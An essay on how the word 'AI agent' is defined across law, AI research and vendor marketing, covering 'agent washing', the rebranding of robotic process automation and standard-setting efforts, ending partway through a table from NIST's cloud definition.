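# What counts as an "AI agent": how marketing changed the word, and what that does to regulation and evaluation

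## What "agent" meant before it became a product name

In current usage, an AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone as well as answering questions. "Agentic AI" is sometimes a synonym and sometimes a name for several such systems working together. The products sold as agents have little in common. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found the word applied to systems ranging from those that give one response to one prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Legislators, standards bodies and researchers are writing rules and tests for agents, but they disagree about which products they mean. The lack of a fixed meaning is a real problem if it lets a company avoid a legal duty or makes a test score misleading, but a much smaller one if the word is only advertising.

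### Acting for someone else

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, traced the computing definitions of their day to two everyday meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission.

Lawyers use the word in the second sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the US common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests first. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model instruction that juries in the western United States may hear, more plainly defines an agent as a person who performs services for another under an agreement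 and subject to the other's control.

In agency law, an agent with authority can bind the principal to a contract, and that authority extends beyond literal instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who asks an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, without saying how. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over rivals charging $100 and $75. That choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person in the same position could believe the boss would agree to it. An agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable. These rules assume that the agent is someone who can consent and wants to avoid being sued.

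A computer program cannot be an agent at common law because it is not a person who can hold rights and owe duties. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, compared a program that enters into transactions to a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had gone off on a "frolic", but the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction. Desai and Riedl take the same view of systems built on language models and think it a mistake to equate them with human agents.

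Economists also define agency as a relationship between a principal and an agent, but they look for delegated discretion where lawyers look for a right of control. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages another person to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to that person. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would wish. The resulting cost has three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the best ones for the principal. Both fields define an agent by authority, meaning on whose behalf and with what permission someone acts.

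### Acting on an environment

AI researchers mostly took up the first everyday use. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which Franklin and Graesser quote, applies the word to anything that we can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. This definition depends on what a system can do, not on whether anyone sent it or gave it permission. It also excludes very little. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if input counts as perceiving and output as acting, every program is an agent.

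Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and said explicitly that it was not meant to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They wanted to study the rational agent, which selects the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves through trial and reward, has a narrower technical meaning. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the agent is the learner and decision maker, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step *t* the agent receives a description of the environment's state, *S*ₜ, and selects an action, *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward *R*ₜ₊₁, together with the next state, *S*ₜ₊₁. Its goal is the highest expected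 return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to a final step *T*:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *R*ₜ₊₂ + … + *R*ᴛ

Sutton and Barto preferred "agent" to the engineers' term "controller" because more readers would understand it. They treat anything the decision maker cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's own motors usually fall outside the agent. In their example of a robot that collects empty soda cans, the agent is only the component that decides, from the battery level, whether to search, wait or recharge, though a salesperson would call the whole machine the agent.

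### The dispute of the 1990s

Commercial excitement about agents is older than language models. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) quotes a British newspaper's prediction that agent-based computing would be "the next significant breakthrough in software development", and cites a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion by 2000. It also cites the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI.

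Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the lack of an agreed definition was fatal. If people were building useful applications, it hardly mattered that they differed over terminology. Their worry was that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse, and so they set out two notions of it. On the weak notion, an agent has four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions;
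- social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents and possibly with people;
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in good time;
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The stronger notion adds concepts that people normally apply to one another, such as belief, intention and obligation. Almost anything qualifies if we apply them loosely. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from Yoav Shoham, another AI researcher, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it "believes" that we want it to. The description is coherent but useless, because everybody already has a simpler explanation of a light switch. Talk of beliefs is useful only when a system is too complicated to explain mechanically. The strong notion therefore depends partly on how much the observer knows, which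 makes it awkward to write into a rule.

Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents more sharply from ordinary programs. They collected ten definitions from companies and laboratories, suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind, and repeatedly used a payroll program as a test case. IBM's definition, for instance, required "some degree of independence", and they asked whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

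Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses the environment and acts on it, over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, though one that watches the typist and corrects errors as they appear might pass. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accepted. They conceded that their class was too large to be of much use without further properties, such as learning or mobility. Flexibility, meaning that the system's actions are not scripted, was another of these optional properties. A scripted system could therefore be an agent under this 1996 definition,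 provided that it kept running and responded to the effects of what it did.

### What language models added

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot pay a bill or open a file. Developers get it to act by building a scaffold, or harness, around it. The scaffold is ordinary software that passes instructions to the model, records earlier steps and offers a list of tools. Sometimes the model's output is a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as a search, a payment or a file edit. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit.

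Either a programmer or the model can decide the order of the steps. In a fixed workflow, the programmer writes the sequence in advance (read the complaint, have the model summarise it, file the summary), and the model completes its step but cannot add another. In other systems, the model's output determines what happens next. Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much that output controls the program. In a "simple processor", the lowest level, it has no effect on the program's course. In a "router", it picks between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the "tool call" level, the model selects a function and the details to pass to it. A "multi-step agent" also controls whether the program continues and with which step, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it. Some vendors now reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, but *The Term 'Agent'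 Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) documents looser uses alongside this one.

Software agents have changed considerably since the 1990s. Desai and Riedl point out that earlier ones, such as web crawlers and automated trading systems, had a finite set of possible responses, even if the set was too large to test in full. A language model can produce any sentence, so its set of possible responses is not finite. Its effects, however, also depend on the software that receives its output. A system instructed to buy two pints of blueberries cannot do so unless the shop accepts the order.

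### Five test products

The following five products are imaginary but ordinary, and they make it easier to see where definitions part company.

1. The invoice bot reads invoices in a fixed format and copies the amounts into an accounting program, following a script with no learned component. It can change only the fields that the script names, and a clerk approves each batch before any money leaves the company.
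2. The document chatbot reads an employee's question and the company's documents, and writes an answer. It changes nothing, so there is nothing to approve.
3. The refund chatbot reads a customer's messages and order history, and can issue refunds up to a set limit through a single interface to the payment system. No person approves a refund below the limit, and a member of staff decides on anything above it.
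4. The shopping browser agent reads any web page its user could open, and can fill in forms, place orders and pay with the user's card. The user approves once, by making the request, and does not see the order again before payment.
5. The coding agent reads a software project's files and, through a shell (a command line that controls the computer), can edit them, install programs and run code for hours. A developer sets the task and reviews the result, but nobody approves the individual commands.

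The last four could all use the same language model. They differ in their scaffolds and permissions, which a buyer cannot learn from the word "agent".

| Product | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Franklin and Graesser | Level in Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | No: takes no initiative | No: a payroll program in all but name | None: contains no model |
| Document chatbot | No: only responds | Doubtful: affects nothing but the next question | Simple processor |
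| Refund chatbot | Doubtful: acts alone, but only when a customer writes | Arguable: a refund alters the record it reads next | Tool call |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes | Yes, while the order lasts | Multi-step agent |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Fully autonomous agent |

All five are agents on a loose reading of Russell and Norvig, but none is an agent in the common law. The refund chatbot is the hardest to classify, although it moves money without asking anyone. The coding agent's top grade is also debatable because Mitchell and colleagues, in their text, reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The same product might therefore rank one level lower in a tightly restricted shell.

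### Label, definition and legal trigger

The word "agent" on a company's sales page is a label. A definition is a passage in a document, such as a textbook or a technical standard, that says what the word covers in that document. Most definitions don't bind anyone. A legal trigger is a defined term on which a legal duty depends.

Under the common law of agency, whether one party is legally responsible for another's conduct may have little to do with appearances. DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a woman sued over an e-mail that a website operator had posted about her, and also sued the site's commercial sponsor, which had given the operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not responsible for the operator's conduct because it had no right to control what the operator published, even though it hoped to benefit from the site. US statutes on electronic commerce use the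 phrase "electronic agent" for certain programs, but in DeMott's account they still treat those programs as tools.

Air Canada tried to use the word "agent" to avoid liability. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline argued before a Canadian civil tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. The airline's responsibility for what it told customers did not depend on what the chatbot was called.

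A vague label does legal harm only where a duty or a measurement depends on it. Suppose a law required every seller of an "AI agent" to publish a safety report without defining the term. The refund chatbot's maker could rename it an assistant and argue that the law did not apply, while the invoice bot's maker might have to report on a script because it had advertised the script as an agent. Or suppose a government survey asked companies how many AI agents they run. A company with all five test products could truthfully answer five, two or none, depending on whether it used Russell and Norvig's definition, the weak notion or the common law, so the total for the whole economy would be of little use.

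## Relabelled products: Gartner's estimate and the vendors' own definitions

The best-known estimate of how many companies sell AI agents comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises both buyers and suppliers of technology. In a press release of 25 June 2025, Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing", which it defined as rebranding existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities". Its examples were AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (RPA), which is software that repeats scripted steps across other programs' screens. Gartner estimated that "only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real" (Gartner, 2025).

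Gartner named none of the 130 in the release and did not explain how it had counted them. It also did not say how many thousands of vendors it had in mind, and 130 is 6.5% of 2,000 but only 1.3% of 10,000. The release reports a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but Gartner asked them how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI, not which vendors were genuine. It referred clients to a separate report for more detail. Gartner sells guidance on choosing software, so it stands to gain when buyers find the market confusing. The estimate may still be about right, but it is an analyst's judgement that outsiders cannot check.

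It is also unclear what a vendor must sell to be "real". Gartner analyst Anushree Verma advised companies to use agents where they need decisions, automation for routine workflows and assistants for simple retrieval. Two months later, Gartner (2025) added that agents can perform complex tasks end to end, such as watching a network for attacks and starting a response. On that basis, the invoice bot is automation and the document chatbot is an assistant, while the shopping and coding agents qualify. The refund chatbot makes decisions, but whether a refund is a complex task is a matter of opinion, so its maker may or may not be among the 130 vendors Gartner considers real.

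### From an estimate to a test

The estimate changed as others repeated it. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) kept the word "estimating" and the unit, vendors. ITPro's *'Agent washing' is here* changed the 130 vendors to 130 "real agentic AI products", and PYMNTS's *How to Recognize 'Agent Washing' Before AI Leaves You out to Dry* changed them to "AI agent systems". *What Is AI Agent Washing* (2025), by the business writer Bernard Marr, said that of thousands of products "tested", only 130 lived up to the claim, though Gartner had not said that it tested anything. The news site AlgeriaTech misattributed a different part of the release, Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects, to a poll of "over 3,400 organizations".

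These slips matter because one vendor can sell both a real agent and a relabelled chatbot, so a count of vendors reveals little about products. Referring to a test also implies criteria and a pass mark that a buyer could ask about, but Gartner had published neither.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) warned about "agentic" features in supply-chain planning software, which companies use to forecast demand and decide what to stock. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx told a conference in Barcelona that most of the features on sale interpret queries, make recommendations and support conversation, without fundamentally changing how anyone makes decisions. Snoeckx said truly autonomous planning would require software to generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Any vendor claiming to do this from end to end before 2027, Snoeckx said, was overstating what is possible. Snoeckx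 gave no count and named no vendors, but this warning is easier to use than Gartner's previous one because a buyer can ask to see each of the three steps in a demonstration.

### How five vendors define an agent

Anyone who accuses a company of agent washing assumes that people know what a genuine agent is, but the large vendors disagree about this. Their current definitions appear in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Salesforce's *Everything You Need to Know About AI Agents in 2026* and Microsoft's *AI Agents FAQ*. A fifth definition, from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, appears in Ou's *What is an AI agent?* (2026).

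| Vendor | What an agent is | The simplest thing that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A system that independently accomplishes tasks "on your behalf", with a language model controlling the workflow | A model that picks its own tools and recognises when the job is complete |
| Anthropic | A model that "directs its own processes and tool use" | A model that plans, acts, checks the result and repeats |
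| LangChain | A system in which a language model decides the application's control flow | A router, in which the model picks one of several written paths |
| Salesforce | A system that understands context and acts for a business without continuous human input | By its text, something beyond a chatbot; by its list of types, a chatbot with preset answers |
| Microsoft | A system that pursues a set goal by acting on what it perceives | A simple program that follows rules |

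OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain all ask whether the model or the programmer chooses the next step, but they set the threshold in different places. Suppose a model reads each customer's message and sends it to one of three scripts, for general questions, refunds or technical support. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an earlier engineering guide, classes an almost identical example as a workflow, because the paths are already in the code. Ou counts it as an agent, though barely. Ou would prefer engineers to place each system on a six-level scale, from handwritten logic to a system that builds and remembers its own tools, rather than argue about which ones are "really" agents. LangChain sells monitoring and testing tools for agents, which gives it a commercial reason to like a low threshold, but its earlier post *What is an agent?* acknowledged that the definition was "not perfect".

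OpenAI and Salesforce also describe their systems as acting "on behalf of" a user or a business, which implies that someone authorised them to act. Neither definition depends on what permission anyone gave, so the phrase adds little to either.

Several of these companies use the word more loosely than their own definitions allow. OpenAI says simple chatbots and systems that answer in a single turn are not agents. Yet the first code sample in its guide is a "Weather agent" with one tool, for looking up the weather, and a later sample runs an agent to name the capital of the United States. In these samples, though, "Agent" is the name of a component in OpenAI's programming kit, and a programmer is unlikely to mistake it for a claim about autonomy.

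Salesforce's use of the word is harder to excuse, because the company itself tells managers that agents and chatbots "aren't the same". It then lists eight types of agent and illustrates the first with a basic chatbot that gives preset answers to common questions. In its instructions for beginners, the reader first builds an "agent" that answers questions, then decides whether it may take any action. Another Salesforce page, Duraipandian's *What Are AI Agents?*, defines agents as systems that understand and respond to customer enquiries without human intervention, and adds that many customer service chatbots are agents.

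### The test products under two definitions

OpenAI's definition is among the stricter ones and Microsoft's is the broadest.

| Product | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | No: it has no language model, and a script fixes every step | Yes: it follows rules and acts on what it reads |
| Document chatbot | No: the model writes an answer but controls no workflow | Probably: its only action is to answer |
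| Refund chatbot | Yes, if the model decides on the refund | Yes: it pays out in response to a message |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes: the model chooses each page and step until it has placed the order | Yes: it pursues a goal by acting on web pages |
| Coding agent | Yes: the model selects commands, corrects its errors and decides when to stop | Yes: it changes files in response to what it finds |

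Microsoft's example of an agent, software that flags student applications with missing information and sends a confirmation e-mail, is hardly more complex than the invoice bot. But further down the same page, Microsoft writes that agents differ from traditional automation because they can adapt to context and handle exceptions, neither of which the invoice bot can do. The page could therefore be quoted both by a seller who calls the bot an agent and by a disappointed customer who disputes it.

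The document chatbot is harder to classify than the table suggests. A Microsoft product page lists "simple prompt-and-response agents" as the lowest kind of agent, which would include the chatbot. OpenAI's definition excludes it, but if the chatbot's model chooses when to search the company's files, it has the same structure as the weather agent.

Whether the refund chatbot is an agent depends on whether its model or ordinary code decides on the refund. OpenAI recommends agents for approving refunds because the task involves judgement and exceptions, and it expects an agent to hand control back to a person when it fails. A chatbot whose model weighs the complaint, issues the refund and passes larger claims to staff fits that description well. If the model only works out what the customer wants and ordinary code applies the refund policy, the code controls the workflow and the product is not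 an agent. Neither a customer nor a regulator who looked only at the sales page would see a difference between the two versions.

So a company that sells the invoice bot as an agent is agent washing by Gartner's definition, but is describing it accurately by Microsoft's. That would complicate any legal claim that the label alone deceived buyers. Microsoft's definition also lets RPA vendors who now sell "agentic automation" defend that label.

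### "Agent" in Microsoft's Copilot line

In its 2024 announcements, Microsoft extended the word "agent" across a family of assistants. Copilot was an assistant that answered a user's prompts, and Copilot Studio let companies build their own assistants. ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview* described a real change in what the Studio's products could do. Developers had been writing conversation trees by hand, with a branch for each thing a customer might say, and the new features were meant to make that unnecessary. The agents could also use o1, an OpenAI model that breaks a task into steps.

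Microsoft applied the word "agent" to autonomous software and also to software that answers prompts, which Copilot already did. CRN's *Microsoft To Grant Users More Access To Autonomous AI Agent Capabilities* quotes a blog post in which Microsoft's marketing chief, Jared Spataro, wrote that every organisation would have agents "ranging from simple prompt-and-response to fully autonomous". Copilot kept its name and became the place where users would interact with all these agents.

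When Microsoft released its autonomous agents in public preview, it also added two agents to Teams, its meeting software. The Facilitator mainly writes summaries, and the Interpreter can imitate a speaker's voice in another language. The trade publication Techzine remarked that Microsoft was stretching the definition of an agent, since not all of the new features were truly autonomous. It contrasted them with the "real" agents, which can start work without a prompt. That is a change in function that a buyer or an auditor would want to know about. Meeting summaries are useful, but software sold as an assistant could have written them too.

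Salesforce applied its new Agentforce brand to a similar mixture. Its September 2024 launch announcement (insideHPC, *Salesforce Unveils Agentforce*, 2024) promised autonomous agents that analyse data, make decisions and take action. A company text from the previous month, distributed by Publicnow (2024), explains that developers can assemble an agent's actions from custom code, prompt templates and "flows", Salesforce's automated sequences of steps. Agentforce added software to reason about which of these actions to use. The telecoms company One NZ, which Salesforce now presents as a customer success, uses Agentforce to answer common questions and log service cases. Agents that manage plan upgrades and book shop appointments are still part of One NZ's "long-term vision".

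### Whether the ambiguity is strategic

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) offer a less innocent explanation for all this than ordinary untidiness. Polysemy is when one word has several related meanings. Most of it is harmless, and language could not work without it. They call it strategic when speakers exploit the range of meanings for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one.

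In everyday use, they argue, an "agent" is autonomous, has goals, can deliberate and may be morally responsible for what it does. In AI, the word often means only a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps in a loop. Google advertises agents that show "reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy to make decisions, and journalists respond by asking in headlines who is to blame when agents make mistakes. If someone objects, a developer can reply that an agentic system is just a model calling tools in a loop. Meanwhile, they argue, the company has benefited from the attention and investment that the everyday meaning attracts.

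LaCroix and colleagues criticize this because the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it, though they do not claim that companies plan it. They don't accept disclaimers or scare quotes as an excuse. They grant that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history, but they object to switching between the two meanings. They want researchers to use plain, literal terms wherever the public is likely to be misled.

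Vendors may have started calling their products agents because the products improved, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Part of the increase in running time probably reflects users' growing trust, because running time rose smoothly and did not jump when new models came out.

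In June 2025 Gartner's Verma said that models lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals on their own. That description is now out of date for the best systems. Anthropic has since published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote over 11 days, working largely autonomously. This progress also weakens one of LaCroix and colleagues' arguments, that "agentic AI" mostly relabels old architectures. The loop is old, but one that gets stuck after two steps and one that completes a major proof are very different products, even if their diagrams look the same.

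The same product can also sit at different points on the scale. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. One developer may therefore supervise the software closely while another lets it work unattended. A vendor who calls it an agent in both cases is not obviously misleading anyone.

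Some mislabelling may not be meant to mislead. Marr points out that people use "agent" in many contexts, and that AI customer service agents are often just chatbots that can only give advice or connect the customer to a person. Programmers may be starting to agree on what the word means. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that it might finally have an agreed enough meaning "to be useful jargon". He defines an agent as a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

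Improvement explains why coding products are called agents, but not why Salesforce's chatbot with preset answers or Microsoft's rule-following programs are, since these gained no new abilities. Their label is partly defensible, because both companies list types of agent, such as reflex, goal-based and utility-based, from the academic tradition of Russell and Norvig, in which nearly any program qualifies. But Salesforce uses the narrow meaning to persuade managers that agents are better than chatbots, and the broad one a few paragraphs later to count a chatbot as an agent. This is close to what LaCroix and colleagues describe, whether or not Salesforce intended it. OpenAI also varies its wording with its audience. It gives engineers a definition with criteria they can check, while in *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* it promises executives a system that can "plan, decide,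 and act independently".

The theory is weakest on the retreat to a word's narrow meaning. In their discussion of "agent", LaCroix and colleagues give no example of a vendor who made this retreat when challenged. Air Canada did the reverse, using the richest meaning available, when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. If neither intention nor an actual retreat is necessary, using almost any popular technical word with a flattering everyday sense will count as glosslighting. The theory is more useful as a warning about incentives than as a way to tell honest vendors from dishonest ones.

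The ambiguity also affects researchers who aren't marketing a product. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions and argues that such differences make results hard to compare, because researchers may be testing quite different abilities under one name. It also cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent and hesitated to give it instructions, because they could not tell how much it would do.

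In its study of autonomy, Anthropic counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, rather than using the definition it gives the public. It did so because it can see individual tool calls by its customers' software but often cannot tell how that software is built. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample presumably includes fixed workflows, which Anthropic elsewhere says are not agents, so these figures don't measure how often a person is watching when the model chooses its own steps.

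## Robotic process automation: an earlier label that drifted

Robotic process automation (RPA), which Gartner lists among the products that vendors now relabel as agents, got its own name from marketing. TechTarget's *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation* traces the name to 2012, when Phil Fersht, chief analyst at HFS Research, wrote a blog post about "robotic automation", a kind of outsourcing with people as "an optional extra". Later that year Pat Geary, chief marketing officer of the British software company Blue Prism, added the word "process". Geary had already offered companies a "virtual, robotic, workforce" for their back offices in *Blue Prism* (2012), a June interview with the trade site Sourcingfocus.

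The software existed before the name "robotic process automation" (RPA). Blue Prism's founders began in 2001 by focusing on bank staff who repeated the same tasks across several computer systems. Its later rival UiPath began in 2005 with a tool that could read words on a screen and intercept clicks. The co-founder of Automation Anywhere now describes its 2003 products as RPA, but admits that the term "wasn't fully defined yet". A post on a London School of Economics blog pointed out that these systems were software, not physical robots, but that the phrase had been "very successful in attracting attention".

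### How a bot copies an invoice

Many offices have two programs that hold related information but cannot exchange it, so a clerk copies it across by hand. Connecting the programs properly would mean altering at least one of them. Blue Prism's solution, which it had working by 2007, was software that operates the same screens as the clerk. The invoice bot from the five test products might run this script:

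1. Open the next invoice and read the text beside "Invoice number", "Supplier" and "Total".
2. Switch to the accounting program and click "New invoice".
3. Paste the three values into the first, second and third boxes.
4. If a value is missing, move the invoice to a folder for a clerk. Otherwise click "Save".
5. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the accounting program's maker updates the screen. If the update moves the "Save" button, a script that looks for it in its old position clicks on empty space and stops. If the update puts a "Discount" box where "Total" used to be, the script enters every total as a discount until somebody checks the accounts. A clerk would hardly notice either change. A programmer can make the script look for a box by its name, but then it fails when someone renames the box.

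Digitalisation World's *Self-healing RPA* reports that Pegasystems, a software company, blamed bot failures mainly on this dependence on the screen. Pegasystems was launching a product to repair broken bots, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but nobody in the industry seems to dispute that the dependence causes failures.

*The robots are waiting*, the consultancy Deloitte's report on a 2018 survey, defined RPA as the automation of rules-based processes by software that uses the user interface, and listed artificial intelligence among the things RPA is not. Of the five test products, only the invoice bot meets this definition, because a person wrote every rule it follows. The shopping browser agent also clicks through screens designed for people, but a model chooses each click.

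### From "robotic" to "agentic"

The consultancy EY published *Get ready for robots* in 2016, when RPA still had a fairly narrow meaning. In the paper, an "agent" is a human clerk. EY told clients that a robot could cost 10% to 20% as much as an agent in European countries, and that back-office agents could learn to teach robots. It also warned that RPA often couldn't automate a whole process, because many processes start with a phone call or a sheet of paper, and recommended adding other tools, such as software that reads scanned text.

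Such additions soon got their own names. Deloitte used "cognitive automation" for tools based on machine learning and language processing, which it distinguished from RPA. Yet in its 2018 survey only 19% of organisations were focusing on RPA alone, and most were combining it with cognitive tools or process redesign. PwC's *Smarter bots* (2019) called the whole set of tools "intelligent automation". In October 2019 Gartner listed "hyperautomation" first among its technology trends for 2020. In *The era of the intelligent digital worker has arrived*, Blue Prism's Geary described the "digital worker" as "just another team member". By late 2024 UiPath was promoting "agentic automation".

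Some of the renaming reflected real changes in the products. A bot that can read an invoice in any layout is more useful than one that needs a fixed format. But John Cottongim, who ran an automation company, told TechTarget that the basic RPA engines had changed very little in the past few years, and that the text readers, machine learning and chatbots being added to them were not new in themselves. The new names described the most advanced component in the package. An invoice bot with a model that reads any layout could be sold as intelligent automation, even if a programmer had still fixed the order of the steps. That bot would be a "simple processor", the lowest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. "Agentic automation" suggests a bigger change, in which the model decides what to do next, but a buyer who had followed the earlier names had little reason to assume that it did.

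### The IEEE vocabulary

The industry tried to settle its terms. In December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, authorised a project to define them, and in June 2017 it approved the resulting guide, IEEE 2755. Lee Coulter, who chaired the working group, explained in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 2755 standards to bring clarity and objective guidance* that suppliers had borrowed their terms from many different fields, "hundreds of new startups" were making remarkable claims, and the market had become "something of a buyer-beware environment". The market included everything from simple keystroke recorders to IBM's Watson.

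IEEE (2017) grouped its definitions into basic elements, automation concepts and "service intelligence" concepts. Its introduction distinguished the early use of the technology, which replaced rote processing, from later products that combined it with machine learning and could make decisions. IEEE called the whole family "intelligent process automation". It described the guide as neither comprehensive nor exhaustive, and its use as "wholly voluntary". It did not test any product against the definitions.

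By then the name RPA was five years old, and its sellers had little need for a common vocabulary. Pegasystems' *Survey* (2019) quotes a Gartner estimate that RPA revenue grew 63% in 2018, to $846 million, the fastest growth in business software. Eight organisations voted on the guide, including Blue Prism, Automation Anywhere and consultancies such as KPMG. UiPath did not take part.

There is little evidence that the guide changed how anyone sold or bought software. Deloitte wrote its own definitions for its survey a year later. When IEEE published a companion standard in 2019, Coulter said in the IEEE Standards Association announcement that there had "yet to be an effective and objective way to compare products". The companion was more practical than the guide because it sorted more than 140 product features into six areas. A third standard, on managing automation projects, followed in 2020.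 In his account of all three standards, Coulter names no company that had used them to describe or choose a product. IEEE meant the guide to be a "living document" but still lists the 2017 text as the active standard.

### What buyers got

The most quoted figure on RPA's failures comes from EY's 2016 paper, where EY said it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY gave no sample and did not define failure. It also said clients often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it probably saw more than its share of bad projects, and it was selling help with them. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) presented the same range as something "an EY study reveals". Other people, not Gartner, similarly presented Gartner's estimate of 130 vendors as the result of a test.

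Deloitte's survey is better evidence, though Deloitte also sells automation projects. It invited organisations around the world to answer online in June 2018 and received 530 responses. Of the 478 that reported their progress, 4% were running more than 50 robots, up from 3% the year before, and more than a third had not started. Deloitte also reported that over 90% found that RPA had met or exceeded their expectations for productivity, compliance and implementation cost. But only 81 respondents answered that question, all from organisations that were already implementing or scaling RPA, so the result excludes companies that gave up after a trial.

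Pegasystems' survey has the same weakness because it polled only current users, 509 decision makers at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 87% had experienced some bot failures, a figure that Pegasystems later used to advertise its self-repairing bots. But about half of that group called the amount of breakage small, and only 6% of all respondents called it quite large. On average, companies deployed 39% of their bots on schedule. Even so, 67% said that automation had worked better than they expected, and 8% said worse. Pegasystems sold RPA but wanted customers to move to a broader alternative it also sold, and its technology chief called bots "band-aids", so the survey's favourable answers are more convincing than its unfavourable ones.

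RPA seems to have been useful software that many companies found slow to install and hard to expand. These surveys don't show that the drifting name caused the trouble, since none of their published findings covers whether buyers misunderstood what they were buying. EY mostly blamed poor planning, such as starting with too complicated a process or skipping the business case. Of the ten mistakes EY listed, the closest to a naming problem was assuming that RPA was all a company needed, when much of the work still required a person or another tool.

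### How the US government defined the cloud

Cloud computing had the same problem a few years earlier. TechTarget's *What is cloud washing?* explains that vendors applied the term to anything that reached the customer over the internet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, says it worked through 15 drafts of a definition before publishing the final text in September 2011. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five essential characteristics, most of which a buyer can turn into practical checks.

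| Characteristic | What it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand self-service | Customers can obtain computing capacity automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff | Order a server at midnight |
| Broad network access | The service works over a network, by standard means, on many kinds of device | Open it on a phone and a workstation |
| Resource pooling | Many customers share the provider's equipment, which the provider reassigns as demand changes | Difficult from outside: ask the provider |
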